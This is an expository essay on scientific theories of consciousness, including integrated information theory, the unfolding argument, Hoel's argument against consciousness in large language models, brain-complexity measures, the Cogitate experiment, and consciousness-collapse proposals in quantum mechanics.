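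Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people look at a figure against a background. About a tenth of a second after the picture appears, signals returning from higher areas raise the activity of the first visual area of the cortex. This rise is missing when masking or anaesthesia prevents people from seeing the figure. These results fit Lamme's theory. They also fit the idea that consciousness depends on some job the returning signals do, such as separating the figure from its background, because the loops and the job occur together in a normal brain.

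### Integrated information theory

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from five properties that they think nobody can doubt every experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is made up of parts, it is this particular experience and no other, it is unified, and it has definite limits. They then assume that a conscious physical system must have five matching properties. They acknowledge that nobody has proved this is the only way to get from the properties of experience to those of a physical system.

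The first requirement is **intrinsic cause-effect power**, which means the system's present state must make a difference to the system itself. The relay meets this requirement only when its loop is closed, because its present state then helps keep it on.

The system must also be unified. Suppose you cut it in two, so that neither part can affect the other. Φ is roughly the amount of cause-effect power lost under the least damaging cut. Two relays that each have their own loop but no connection between them lose no cause-effect power when you cut between them, so Φ for the pair is zero. If several overlapping systems have some Φ, only the one with the most is conscious, and supporters of the theory call it a complex.

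The theory is also meant to explain what an experience is like, and *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) describes the procedure. Each group of units that has both a cause and an effect within the complex specifies a "distinction", and distinctions are related when their causes or effects overlap. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure. Supporters hold that this structure accounts for everything in the experience "with no additional ingredients".

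A feedforward network has no Φ. Something outside the network sets its first layer, and its last layer affects nothing within the network, so neither can belong to a complex. With those layers excluded, the same is true of the next ones in, and so on until none are left. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* gives the example of a light sensor with two parts, a detector and an output. The detector affects the output but the output doesn't affect the detector, so the sensor is unconscious, and a much more complicated feedforward network would be too.

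These claims set the theory apart from views based on behaviour or computation. Tononi and Koch say that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain, because its experience would depend on how its physical parts affect one another. They also want to explain why the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, seems to have little to do with consciousness. People who lose most of it become unsteady and slur their speech, but they don't complain of being less conscious.

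### Simple systems with large Φ

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a large Φ might be necessary for consciousness but denies that it is sufficient, because some very simple systems have an enormous Φ.

He used an earlier definition of Φ that is easier to calculate. You divide the system into parts A and B, hold B fixed, set A at random, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies. Then you swap the roles of A and B, measure again, and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division where that total is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

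Aaronson's system takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at a series of points. If the list is 3 and 2, the polynomial is 3 + 2x, which equals 5 when x is 1 and 7 when x is 2. Changing either number on the list changes both results. In longer lists too, each part depends on the rest as much as it possibly can, wherever you divide the system. For a slightly modified version with n numbers, each of which can take p values, he found that

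Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

This is half the information the system can hold. With about a hundred trillion numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, Φ would be larger than any plausible figure for the human brain. Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial, which is also how CDs and DVDs correct errors. A supporter of the theory could object that a DVD player doesn't feed its results back in, but an engineer could easily connect its output to its input, and it is hard to believe that this would make the player more conscious than a person.

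The system doesn't need vast numbers of wires either. Aaronson says that codes in which each output depends on only a few inputs have much the same effect. Doerig and colleagues list grids of simple logic gates among the systems whose Φ has no upper limit.

Tononi accepted that such grids have large Φ and concluded that they would be conscious. He asked Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Nothing happens and looking takes no intelligence, but you still experience an expanse in which every spot has a place among the others. Tononi thought that grid-like areas of the cortex produce this experience, so it seemed less absurd to him that a grid could have an experience. *Why does time feel the way it does?* applies a similar idea to time, using a grid with directed connections that forms part of a larger complex.

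Many researchers find this hard to believe. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports that a prominent group called the theory pseudoscience, partly because it implies that a grid of logic gates could be conscious even while inactive.

Aaronson thinks that checking a theory of consciousness against common sense about clear cases is almost the only way to test it, since nobody can observe another system's experience. Tononi has a point that intuitions about strange systems are unreliable, as Chalmers said about neurons and silicon. But if we set those intuitions aside, the case for the theory has to come from human brains, which are intelligent and active as well as highly integrated. Evidence from them can't show that integration would be enough for consciousness without intelligence and activity, which is what we need to know to judge the grid.

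### Unfolding a small machine

The unfolding argument starts from the fact that a machine without loops can do the work of a machine with them. Consider a unit that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It uses the operation XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If x(t) is the input at step t and s(t) is the output, then

s(t) = x(t) XOR s(t − 1), with s(0) = 0

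The unit needs a loop because each output becomes one of its next inputs. A second machine has four separate XOR gates arranged in a chain. Gate 1 combines the first input with a fixed 0, gate 2 combines the second input with the output of gate 1, and so on. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the two machines work as follows.

| Step | Input | Previous output | New output | Part that produces it in the looped machine | Part that produces it in the chain |
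|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The single unit | Gate 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The single unit | Gate 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The single unit | Gate 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The single unit | Gate 4 |

Replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one in this way is called **unfolding**. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) describes the general method, which is to copy the whole network once for each time step and have each copy pass its signals to the next. The unfolded network works only for as many steps as there are copies. The looped unit can process a fifth input, but the chain has no gate for it.

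A supporter of integrated information theory would have to calculate Φ for the looped machine, but she already knows it is zero for the chain.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue roughly as follows.

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements, which depend in the end on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
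3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures what goes on inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which kind does.
5. Therefore, causal structure theories are either false or untestable.

According to theories that consciousness is a kind of connection structure, a feedforward copy of a conscious system couldn't be conscious. The theories are false if their supporters admit that it could be, and untestable if they deny it, because no experiment could show who was right.

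Suppose surgeons replace the part of your brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. It receives and sends the same signals as the old tissue, so the rest of your brain works as before. You still say you can hear the rain, and you get the same results in every hearing test. A causal structure theorist has to say that your experience of sound has changed or disappeared, although nothing you say or do suggests it.

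The argument also works in the other direction. You can raise a feedforward network's Φ as high as you like, without changing its output, by inserting one of Aaronson's systems and then adding a feedforward network that undoes its effect. Doerig and colleagues say an engineer could use the same method to build a machine that reported seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it was smelling ham.

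Unlike zombies, unfolded systems differ physically from the originals, and mathematicians have proved that such systems are possible. Some real feedforward and recurrent networks also do the same difficult task. Researchers trained feedforward networks to play Atari games better than people, and others later did the same with recurrent networks.

A feedforward copy of a whole brain would be far less practical. If a brain changed its state once a millisecond, unfolding an eighty-year life would take about 2.5 trillion copies of the brain. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. At one copy per millisecond, that period would take only a few hundred copies, though a real brain is harder to copy than a network that changes in discrete steps. The argument requires only that a copy be possible, and the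 hearing implant would be much smaller. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch accept that such copies are possible for computations with a limited number of steps, but conclude that they would be unconscious.

Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ could still be a useful sign of consciousness in people. Recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons than feedforward ones to do the same work, and the skull limits the size of the brain. So a brain that is processing a lot of information would tend to have a large Φ even if Φ had nothing to do with experience.

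### Whether measurements inside the brain count

You can tell the looped unit from the chain by opening them up or by breaking a part. If gate 2 sticks at 0, the chain outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 for the inputs in the table. If the looped unit sticks at 0 after the first step, it outputs 1, 0, 0, 0, because it has no other gates to take over. Doerig and colleagues would treat such interference as another input, which a larger copy could be designed to match. That seems right for any list of interventions drawn up in advance, but the copy's builder has to know what the experimenter will do.

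It is harder to establish whether such differences are evidence about consciousness. Premise 4 is true if it means that we can't simply assume that loops indicate experience. But scientists could find out whether they do by studying people who can report their experiences, then apply the findings elsewhere. Tononi and Koch recommend doing this for patients and others who can't report. We already accept something like this for dreams. A sleeper says nothing while she dreams, but we believe she was conscious because of what she says when she wakes, and researchers can look for brain activity that goes with such reports.

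In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that science can't use experience itself as data, only reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They think this rules out defending integrated information theory by appealing to what each of us knows about our own experience, since other people can learn of it only from what we say.

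This is a good reply to someone who relies on introspection alone, but it doesn't show that causal structure theories are untestable. If people reliably reported seeing pictures while the loops in their visual areas were inactive, that would be strong evidence against Lamme's theory. The theory also implies that a person with a feedforward implant would hear nothing, which nobody can check. Many good theories have consequences like that. Physicists accept general relativity because of what they can observe outside black holes, and it also has implications for what happens inside them.

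The comparison is limited because physicists have no equally simple rival theory that fits the same observations as well but differs about the inside. Lamme's theory has such a rival, which says that consciousness depends on the job the loops do. As long as the loops and the job occur together, human evidence supports both theories equally, but they have different implications for the implant. So the argument does show that causal structure theorists need a reason other than people's reports to prefer their theory to this rival.

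### Whether other theories escape

Doerig and colleagues think the argument doesn't apply to theories that define consciousness by its function. Global workspace theory, for instance, requires information to be broadcast, and they describe a feedforward network that does this by copying information from each layer to the next and letting other processes use any layer. They accept that the argument would apply to the theory if its supporters insisted that the broadcasting must involve loops.

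Besides unfolding a network, you can reproduce its behaviour with a lookup table. The parity machine receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, so you could list all sixteen possible sequences with their correct outputs. One row would pair 1, 0, 1, 1 with 1, 1, 0, 1. A machine that looked up its answers in this table would have the same input-output function as the looped unit over four steps, but it wouldn't calculate parity. Similarly, a table large enough to reproduce a person's answers would have no workspace and would broadcast nothing. If the feedforward copy makes theories about loops untestable, the table seems to make theories about workspaces untestable too.

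Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the problem. Hoel (2026) explains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that researchers test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from what happens inside a system with the experience they infer from what the system says and does. A theory can then fail in two ways.

- If the predictions can change while the behaviour stays the same, researchers can replace the system with one that behaves identically, and the predictions will no longer match what they infer.
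- If the predictions depend only on behaviour, the two can never conflict, which was Hoel's complaint about the workspace reported in Claude. He calls such a theory trivial.

Hoel adds a version for programs. For any function a computer can calculate, there is a shortest program that calculates it. A theorist who treats this program differently from a longer one for the same function faces the first problem. If he treats all the programs alike, the details of the program are irrelevant and he faces the second.

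Ganesh (2020), in *C-Wars*, denies that the problem affects functionalist theories. Some critics say that a functionalist's predictions should change along with the behaviour, and Hoel replies that this makes the theory trivial. He seems to be right about theories based only on inputs and outputs. Doerig and colleagues might reply that global workspace theory lies between those theories and theories based on connections, since it requires a certain function inside the system but not certain connections. But that internal function can also differ while the behaviour stays the same, and then only a measurement inside the system could show whether it had a workspace. If researchers may use that measurement, it is hard to see why they may not also measure loops.

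Hanson and Walker also say the difficulty arises because the process said to produce consciousness needn't go with any particular behaviour. Any theorist who thinks that what happens inside a system matters must accept this, so the argument is not a good reason to prefer global workspace theory to Lamme's.

*When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the two sides are closer than they appear. Lamme's theory and integrated information theory both allow a machine made of other material to be conscious if it has the right network structure. In this respect they resemble functionalism, but the functions involved are more fine-grained than the ones Doerig and colleagues consider.

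### Connections that change

Another reply is that real brains learn. Hoel cites proofs by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feedforward network can't replace a recurrent network whose connections change as it works. Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism* explains that O'Reilly-Shah accepts the claim about input-output functions but thinks it becomes weaker as we require a closer match. A system that matched such a network indefinitely would have to preserve the network's changing connections, its organisation in time and its links with its surroundings, so it would hardly have a different structure.

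The parity machine shows the limits of this reply. Suppose that after receiving two 1s the looped unit changes its rule, so that it ignores further inputs and repeats its last output. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 it now gives 1, 1, 0, 0. The old chain still gives 1, 1, 0, 1, so it is no longer a copy. But a chain that also passed along a count of the 1s would give the same outputs as the looped unit, and so would a new table with sixteen rows. Over a limited number of steps, learning makes a copy larger and harder to design, but a copy is still possible.

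According to Hoel, many of the proofs depend on limited resources and do not rule out an infinitely large system that contains every possible history. He thinks such a system would still fail, because someone would have to feed it the whole past along with each new input, which would make its input different in kind from the original's. The chain of gates avoids this objection because each gate receives only its own input and a summary from the previous gate.

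If the experiments last only a few seconds, a fixed copy of the right kind could therefore give the same results as a learning brain. The reply works better against the claim that a copy could stand in for a person throughout life, since nobody could know in advance how much the copy would have to learn. It doesn't show that learning makes us conscious.

### Hoel's argument about language models

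Hoel uses the dilemma to argue that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not conscious. He means a bare model whose connections stay fixed during use, such as the original GPT-4 without added tools. These are the main steps of his argument.

1. A much simpler network, with a single layer between input and output, could give almost exactly the same responses as the model, and so could a huge lookup table.
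2. The table isn't conscious, because only a trivial theory, based on outputs alone, could imply that it was.
3. A theory that isn't trivial and that counts the model as conscious must therefore depend on something that the model has and the table lacks.
4. But the model's outputs are the only evidence that it is conscious, and the table has the same outputs. The theory's predictions will therefore fail to match when someone replaces the model with the table.
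5. So no theory that is both testable and non-trivial counts the model as conscious, and the model isn't conscious.

Hoel makes his main assumption in the last step, where he assumes that trivial theories are false. Otherwise, he says, no scientifically informative theory of consciousness exists. But a theory can be uninformative and still be true. If consciousness were simply a matter of behaving in a certain way, no experiment could refute that claim, and the table might be conscious. Hoel says that readers who reject the assumption can restate his conclusion as a claim about which theories are available, but the restated conclusion no longer implies that language models lack consciousness.

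Step 4 also fits badly with step 2. A theorist might say the model is conscious and the table isn't. Hoel counts this against her because the table's outputs are as strong evidence of consciousness as the model's. But he agrees with her that the table isn't conscious, so it is odd for him to reject her theory because it conflicts with evidence that, on his own view, is misleading.

Hoel thinks people escape the dilemma because they learn continually, perhaps from every experience, while a language model processes the whole conversation again each time it adds to it. He proposes looking for theories that tie consciousness to learning and testing them by observing how a system changes. But his definition of a static system may be too narrow. He calls a system static if the same input would always produce the same output, apart from differences due to chance or to changes that inputs didn't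 cause. The simple parity chain responds to the first 1 with 1 and to the second with 0, so it isn't static by this definition, though most people would say that it remembers without learning. Hoel adds that his argument doesn't rule out consciousness in a language model during training, when its connections do change.

### Whether integrated information theory makes consciousness idle

Herzog and colleagues also object that integrated information theory separates consciousness from everything measurable, so that neither its amount nor its content has any causal power. If so, we couldn't trust what people say about their experiences. But the theory starts from properties that people say their experiences have, so anyone who accepts it would have to give up its starting point.

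As with the water in Block's hydraulic computer, though, a cause still has its effect even if something else could have produced it. If your experience of rain is a structure in your auditory cortex, it helps to cause your remark about the rain, even though an implant could have produced the same remark.

The machine that smells ham is a better example for the critics. The engineer inserted the recurrent part and a network that cancels its effect, so the smell contributes nothing to the report about the cat. If she removed both, the report would be the same. Supporters of the theory therefore have to accept that some systems could have experiences that make no difference to their behaviour, even if ours do.

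Our reports differ from the fuel gauge stuck on "full" because ordinary changes that lower Φ in people, such as deep sleep, usually stop them from reporting too. Doerig and colleagues mention that a practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma and high in waking people. Our reports would fail to track our experience only after changes as unusual as unfolding, which nobody's brain has undergone. Supporters can therefore trust the reports they started from if the theory is true. Having to assume the theory is awkward, because they can't use the reports to show that a structure matters when a system without it would give the same reports.

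Tononi and some of his colleagues defend a bolder claim, that only what exists intrinsically can truly cause anything. On this view, when you decide to raise your arm, you are the true cause, because the complex exists for itself and your individual neurons don't. This would stop consciousness from being idle, but it relies on an unusual sense of "cause". Gate 2 makes a difference to what the chain does, and Tononi and Koch say that feedforward networks can find faces in photographs and detect credit card fraud. Even if such networks don't truly cause their outputs in this sense, we still need a word for what they do, and most people would use "cause". Supporters can answer the charge of idleness more simply by pointing out that the structure makes a difference in our own brains.

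Some critics call the theory dualist instead. Tononi and Koch describe consciousness as "a fundamental property" of systems with certain causal features, which sounds like Chalmers's proposal to treat experience as fundamental, alongside mass and charge. Aaronson says he can imagine beings with a trillion times our Φ and no experience. He thinks that if such beings can't exist, that is a further fact about our world, which nobody could deduce from Φ. A supporter who accepted this and thought a law of nature connected Φ with experience would be a property dualist.

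But the official claim is that the experience is identical to the structure, which isn't dualism. Supporters then have to justify that identity, as type-B physicalists do. They start from properties of experience, such as its unity and definite limits. But two different things could have those properties in common, so this isn't enough to show that the experience and the structure are identical.

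### Five levels of description

People who disagree about the implant may agree about every measurement. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over machine consciousness is about which level of description matters. They set aside the question of what experience is and ask which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. This approach excludes only people who think there is no such pattern.

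The parity machines, along with the lookup table, show where the theories part.

| Level | What it describes | How the machines compare | Views that fit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs for each sequence of inputs | All three are the same over four steps | Behaviourism |
| Computational | The steps that lead from input to output | The loop and the chain both apply XOR repeatedly, while the table does not | Global workspace theory |
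| Intrinsic causal-structural | How the parts affect one another | The loop and the chain differ | Integrated information theory, and recurrent processing theory on one reading |
| Organismic | How a whole organism is organised | None of them is an organism | Theories that tie consciousness to life or the body |
| Organism-environment | How an organism and its surroundings affect each other | None of them is an organism | Theories on which the surroundings help to make up the mind |

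Each level in the table supervenes on the finer levels below it, so unfolding can change the connections without changing the behaviour. Chandaria and colleagues treat the view that only some materials can support consciousness as a separate constraint, because a theorist could combine it with more than one level.

They then built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's estimate of how likely each level is to be the one that matters. For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions they entered. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and isn't an estimate based on observation. Someone confident that computation matters and someone confident that connections matter could enter the same facts about a language model and get very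 different answers.

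## What observations could show that consciousness changes behaviour

One way to find out what consciousness does is to compare what people can do with it and without it. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* traces this work to the 1950s through the 1970s, when neuropsychologists found that patients with amnesia, blindsight or a surgically divided brain could respond to things they had not consciously perceived or did not remember. Later researchers looked for similar effects in healthy people and asked what changes when someone becomes conscious of a stimulus.

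### Comparing conscious and unconscious processing

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues asked people to press one key if a number on a screen was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, the researchers flashed a second number for 43 milliseconds, hidden between strings of random letters. People could hardly tell whether a hidden number had appeared. Yet they answered about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, an effect psychologists call **masked priming**.

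The 1998 experiment is weaker evidence that the brain can process a number unconsciously than it seems. If someone's response times vary by about 100 milliseconds from one trial to the next, a shift of 24 milliseconds would let you guess correctly from a single response whether the two numbers were on the same side of 5 only about 55 per cent of the time. People who guess about the hidden number directly may do about as well. In 2022 Sascha Meyen and colleagues repeated the key-pressing part of the experiment. They found the priming effect again, but no good evidence that the response times contained more information about the hidden numbers than people's guesses did. So people may have been faintly conscious of the numbers.

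Blindsight provides more dramatic examples. One patient, TN, walked down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything, although strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. Another, GY, lost most of the visual cortex on one side as a child. In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked him whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, then let him bet a small or a large amount on his answer. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, so he would have made the most money by always betting the large amount. But he bet it on only about half of the trials he got right. He apparently had the information but couldn't use it to judge how likely he was to be right. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks such patients do see something, but very poorly, and are cautious about saying so. That caution might also explain why GY often bet the small amount.

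A third kind of experiment compares learning with and without awareness. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a sound and then blew a puff of air into their eyes, to see whether they would learn to blink at the sound. In one version the sound was still playing when the puff came, and people learned whether or not they had noticed that the sound predicted the puff. In the other, half a second or a second of silence separated the sound from the puff, and only people who had noticed the connection learned. Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering facts and events, learned the first version normally but not the second.

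This seemed to be a task that people could do only with the help of consciousness. But Peter Lovibond and colleagues reported in 2011 that only people who had noticed the connection learned either version. If they are right, the two kinds of learning don't differ in this way, although noticing the connection still seems to matter. Everybody in these experiments heard the sound and felt the puff, but the people who learned differed from the others in what they knew about the sound, and such knowledge is closer to access consciousness than to experience.

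The same problem affects the other experiments to some degree. Researchers usually count a stimulus as conscious if people can report it, so it is not surprising that people can do more with the stimuli counted as conscious.

### Brain activity and the level of consciousness

Other researchers have looked for something in the brain that changes as consciousness comes and goes. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, but a group around Marcello Massimini developed a practical measure based on similar ideas, the **perturbational complexity index (PCI)**. They send a magnetic pulse through the scalp into the cortex and use electrodes to record which areas respond, and when. They then write the response as a grid of 1s and 0s and compress it like a computer file. The response compresses well if it stays in one place or if the whole cortex does the same thing, so the index is high only if the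 response is both widespread and varied.

In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues reported perturbational complexity index values between 0.44 and 0.67 for healthy, awake people. The value never rose above 0.31 in deep sleep or under midazolam, xenon or propofol anaesthesia. The brain's anatomy doesn't change when someone falls asleep, so the index measures how strongly, and in what ways, the connected areas affect one another at the time.

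The index (PCI) can differ between people who are equally unresponsive. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. PCI stayed high in those given ketamine, who later described vivid dreams, and was low in those given propofol or xenon, who reported no experience.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues then studied 150 people who could say, either at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. An index cutoff of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious cases without error, but the researchers had chosen the cutoff using the same people. They then tested patients with brain injuries who couldn't communicate. The index was above the cutoff in 36 of 38 patients who showed slight signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 who showed none. Those nine may be conscious, but they can't confirm it.

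These results are good evidence that consciousness in people depends on how areas of the brain affect one another. But like the evidence for Lamme's theory, they don't show whether it depends on the connections themselves or on what the connections do, because a brain in deep sleep also stops doing much of what it does when awake.

### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium tried to decide between two theories of that dependence. Supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, where they think Φ is highest. Supporters of global workspace theory emphasise the prefrontal cortex, at the front, which they think helps to broadcast information. Both sides agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before neutral teams collected the data (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing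 of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

The 256 people in the study looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

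| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | At the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front as well | Front and back for the kind of image, but mostly the back for which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the image is visible | At the front, in a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, but no second burst of the predicted kind at the front |
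| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Front and back, briefly | Only brief synchrony at the back, and front-to-back synchrony on some measures but not others |

Global workspace theory predicted a second burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and the absence of this burst was a serious problem for the theory. None of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern, although more than a hundred responded when an image appeared. When the researchers searched less restrictively, they found one electrode that responded to both the image's appearance and its disappearance, but earlier than predicted. Using the same methods, they did find responses to an image's disappearance elsewhere in the brain.

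Integrated information theory did better at predicting how long activity would last, but activity tracked the duration of the image at only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain. The short-lived synchrony was a bigger problem for the theory, because its supporters expect the network behind an experience to stay connected for as long as the experience lasts.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that the results did not fully support the central prediction of either global neuronal workspace theory or integrated information theory, and that the consortium declined to give a verdict. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues admit that they tested ideas about where each theory applies in the brain, which theorists could change while keeping the mathematics. Nobody measured Φ. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace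 and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe plans to test both theories in non-human primates and mice.

The images were always easy to see, so the experiment compared different experiences rather than experience with its absence. That suited its purpose, but it means that even a clear result in favour of one theory would have shown only which brain activity accompanies an experience, not whether the experience has effects that the activity doesn't.

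### What the comparisons leave out

To find out whether experience has an effect of its own, you would have to change the experience while leaving the brain as it was. None of these experiments does that. Damage to GY's brain took away his normal vision on one side, and propofol removes experience by changing how neurons work.

Better controls don't solve the problem. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found two conditions in which people were about equally good at identifying a shape but said more often in one that they had seen it. This helps to separate seeing from doing well at the task, but brain scans still showed a difference in the prefrontal cortex. If speech has physical causes, an experimenter who relies on reports to tell that two experiences differ should expect brain activity to differ too.

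The comparisons are still useful, because they show that the processes that accompany experience affect behaviour. If people could bet and learn just as well, and talk in the same way, without those processes, we would have reason to doubt that consciousness affects what we do. But an epiphenomenalist can accept all these results, because they don't show that experience itself has effects.

| Observation | Consciousness is a brain process | Consciousness is an extra property without effects | Consciousness is an extra property with effects |
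|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious and unconscious processing lead to different behaviour | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Conscious brains do only what physics predicts | Expected | Expected | Surprising, unless the effects look like chance |
| Conscious brains depart from what physics predicts | Surprising | Surprising | Expected |

Only the last observation would strongly favour interactionism, but it would not prove it. When energy seemed to go missing in a kind of radioactive decay, Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an undiscovered particle was carrying it away, and he was right. Physicists who found neurons behaving strangely would likewise look first for an unknown physical cause. They would suspect consciousness only if the strange behaviour came and went with experience and nothing else explained it.

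### Acting where physics leaves the outcome open

The neurophysiologist John Eccles, first with the philosopher Karl Popper and later with the physicist Friedrich Beck, looked for a place where the mind could act without supplying any energy (summarised in Bishop and Nasuto, 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism*). When an impulse reaches the end of a neuron, it doesn't always release the chemical that passes the signal on. Eccles thought that whether it did depended on quantum chance, and that the mind could influence the outcome. He and Beck proposed that mental units called "psychons", each linked to a bundle of about a hundred neurons, changed the chance of release.

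If the mind changes the odds of events in the brain, an experimenter could in principle detect it. Suppose a neuron releases its chemical after 30 per cent of impulses, and an effort of will raises this to 31 per cent. About 50,000 impulses would be enough to show the difference clearly. But nobody can calculate the 30 per cent from basic physics. Experimenters estimate it by watching the neuron, and it varies with calcium levels and with how recently the neuron fired. Someone making an effort of will has a different pattern of brain activity from someone resting, so we would expect the rate to change even if the mind did nothing.

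If the mind does not change the odds of the possible outcomes, there is nothing unusual to detect. It might choose each outcome, but its choices would look like chance over the long run, and it is hard to see how a person could use them to carry out a plan.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum events in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, are involved in consciousness. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warm surroundings would disrupt the required quantum states in less than a trillionth of a second, too quickly to affect a neuron. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time, though still well under a thousandth of a second. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues searched deep underground for the faint radiation predicted by a simple version of a theory similar to Penrose's,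 and ruled that version out. Penrose and Hameroff think the quantum events cause consciousness, so they would still have to explain what the resulting experience does.

Tom Froese's irruption theory is less specific about the mechanism. As Bishop and Nasuto describe it, conscious experience may affect what happens when the physical situation is disordered and leaves several futures open, for instance when somebody makes a real choice. Varied and unpredictable brain activity wouldn't be enough to support the theory, since people who think experience is a physical process can expect such activity too. Bishop and Nasuto say further research is needed to establish whether any of these mechanisms exists. So far nobody has found a departure from physics in the brain that other laboratories have confirmed.

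### Consciousness and quantum collapse

The most mathematically detailed proposal uses a gap in textbook quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a **superposition**, which combines several possible positions. According to the textbooks, a superposition changes smoothly and predictably until somebody measures the particle's position. Then it **collapses** at random to one position, and the Born rule gives the chance of each. But the textbooks don't say exactly what counts as a measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse.

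In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) develop this suggestion without endorsing it. They say physicists tend to reject it because it seems dualist, while philosophers reject interactionist dualism because they think physics leaves no room for it. If consciousness causes collapse, physics does leave room for dualism, so neither group can rely on the other's reason. They also note that a physicalist could accept the suggestion by saying that consciousness is a complex physical property and that a law of physics links it to collapse.

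The simplest version says that consciousness can never be in a superposition. It fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of changing state within a millisecond if left alone. In quantum mechanics this chance at first grows with the square of the time, so within a tenth of a millisecond it is 0.01 per cent. If you measure the system ten times during the millisecond, the total chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and with a thousand measurements it falls to about 0.001 per cent. If consciousness collapsed its own superpositions instantly, it would in effect measure the brain constantly, so a sleeper could never wake up.

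Chalmers and McQueen therefore let superpositions of experiences exist for a while and collapse gradually. They use an equation that physicists had developed for other theories of collapse:

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term describes the ordinary smooth change of the quantum state ψ. The other two push the state towards a definite value of some property A, where dW supplies the randomness and λ sets the speed. If A already has a definite value, it equals its average ⟨A⟩ and both terms vanish. In the version based on integrated information theory, A represents the cause-effect structure that the theory identifies with an experience, so a superposition of very different experiences collapses faster than a superposition of similar ones. *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) discusses whether Φ alone could set the rate. One difficulty is that a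 superposition of an experience of red and an experience of blue with exactly the same Φ would then never collapse.

The theory is testable in principle. According to integrated information theory, even two units that affect each other can have some Φ. A quantum computer could put such a pair into a superposition of being connected and disconnected. If the superposition lasted as long as ordinary quantum mechanics predicts, that would count against combining integrated information theory with fast collapse. Researchers built a promising quantum gate in 2016, but it had no feedback and so probably no Φ. The equivalent test on a person would require isolating them from their surroundings and putting them into a superposition of experiences. So far, physicists have put molecules of about 2,000 atoms into superposition. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), which develops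 a similar theory, says that whether consciousness is involved in collapse is still an open empirical question.

Even a successful test would face the same problem as the experiments on awareness. If brains collapsed superpositions exactly when they were conscious, the cause might be consciousness or whatever physical state accompanies it. Chalmers and McQueen agree that no experiment could separate these possibilities if the two always occur together. They would favour consciousness as the cause because it would then have effects, and because a basic law of nature ought to involve a basic property. Both reasons will appeal mainly to people who already think that consciousness is a basic property and want it to have effects.

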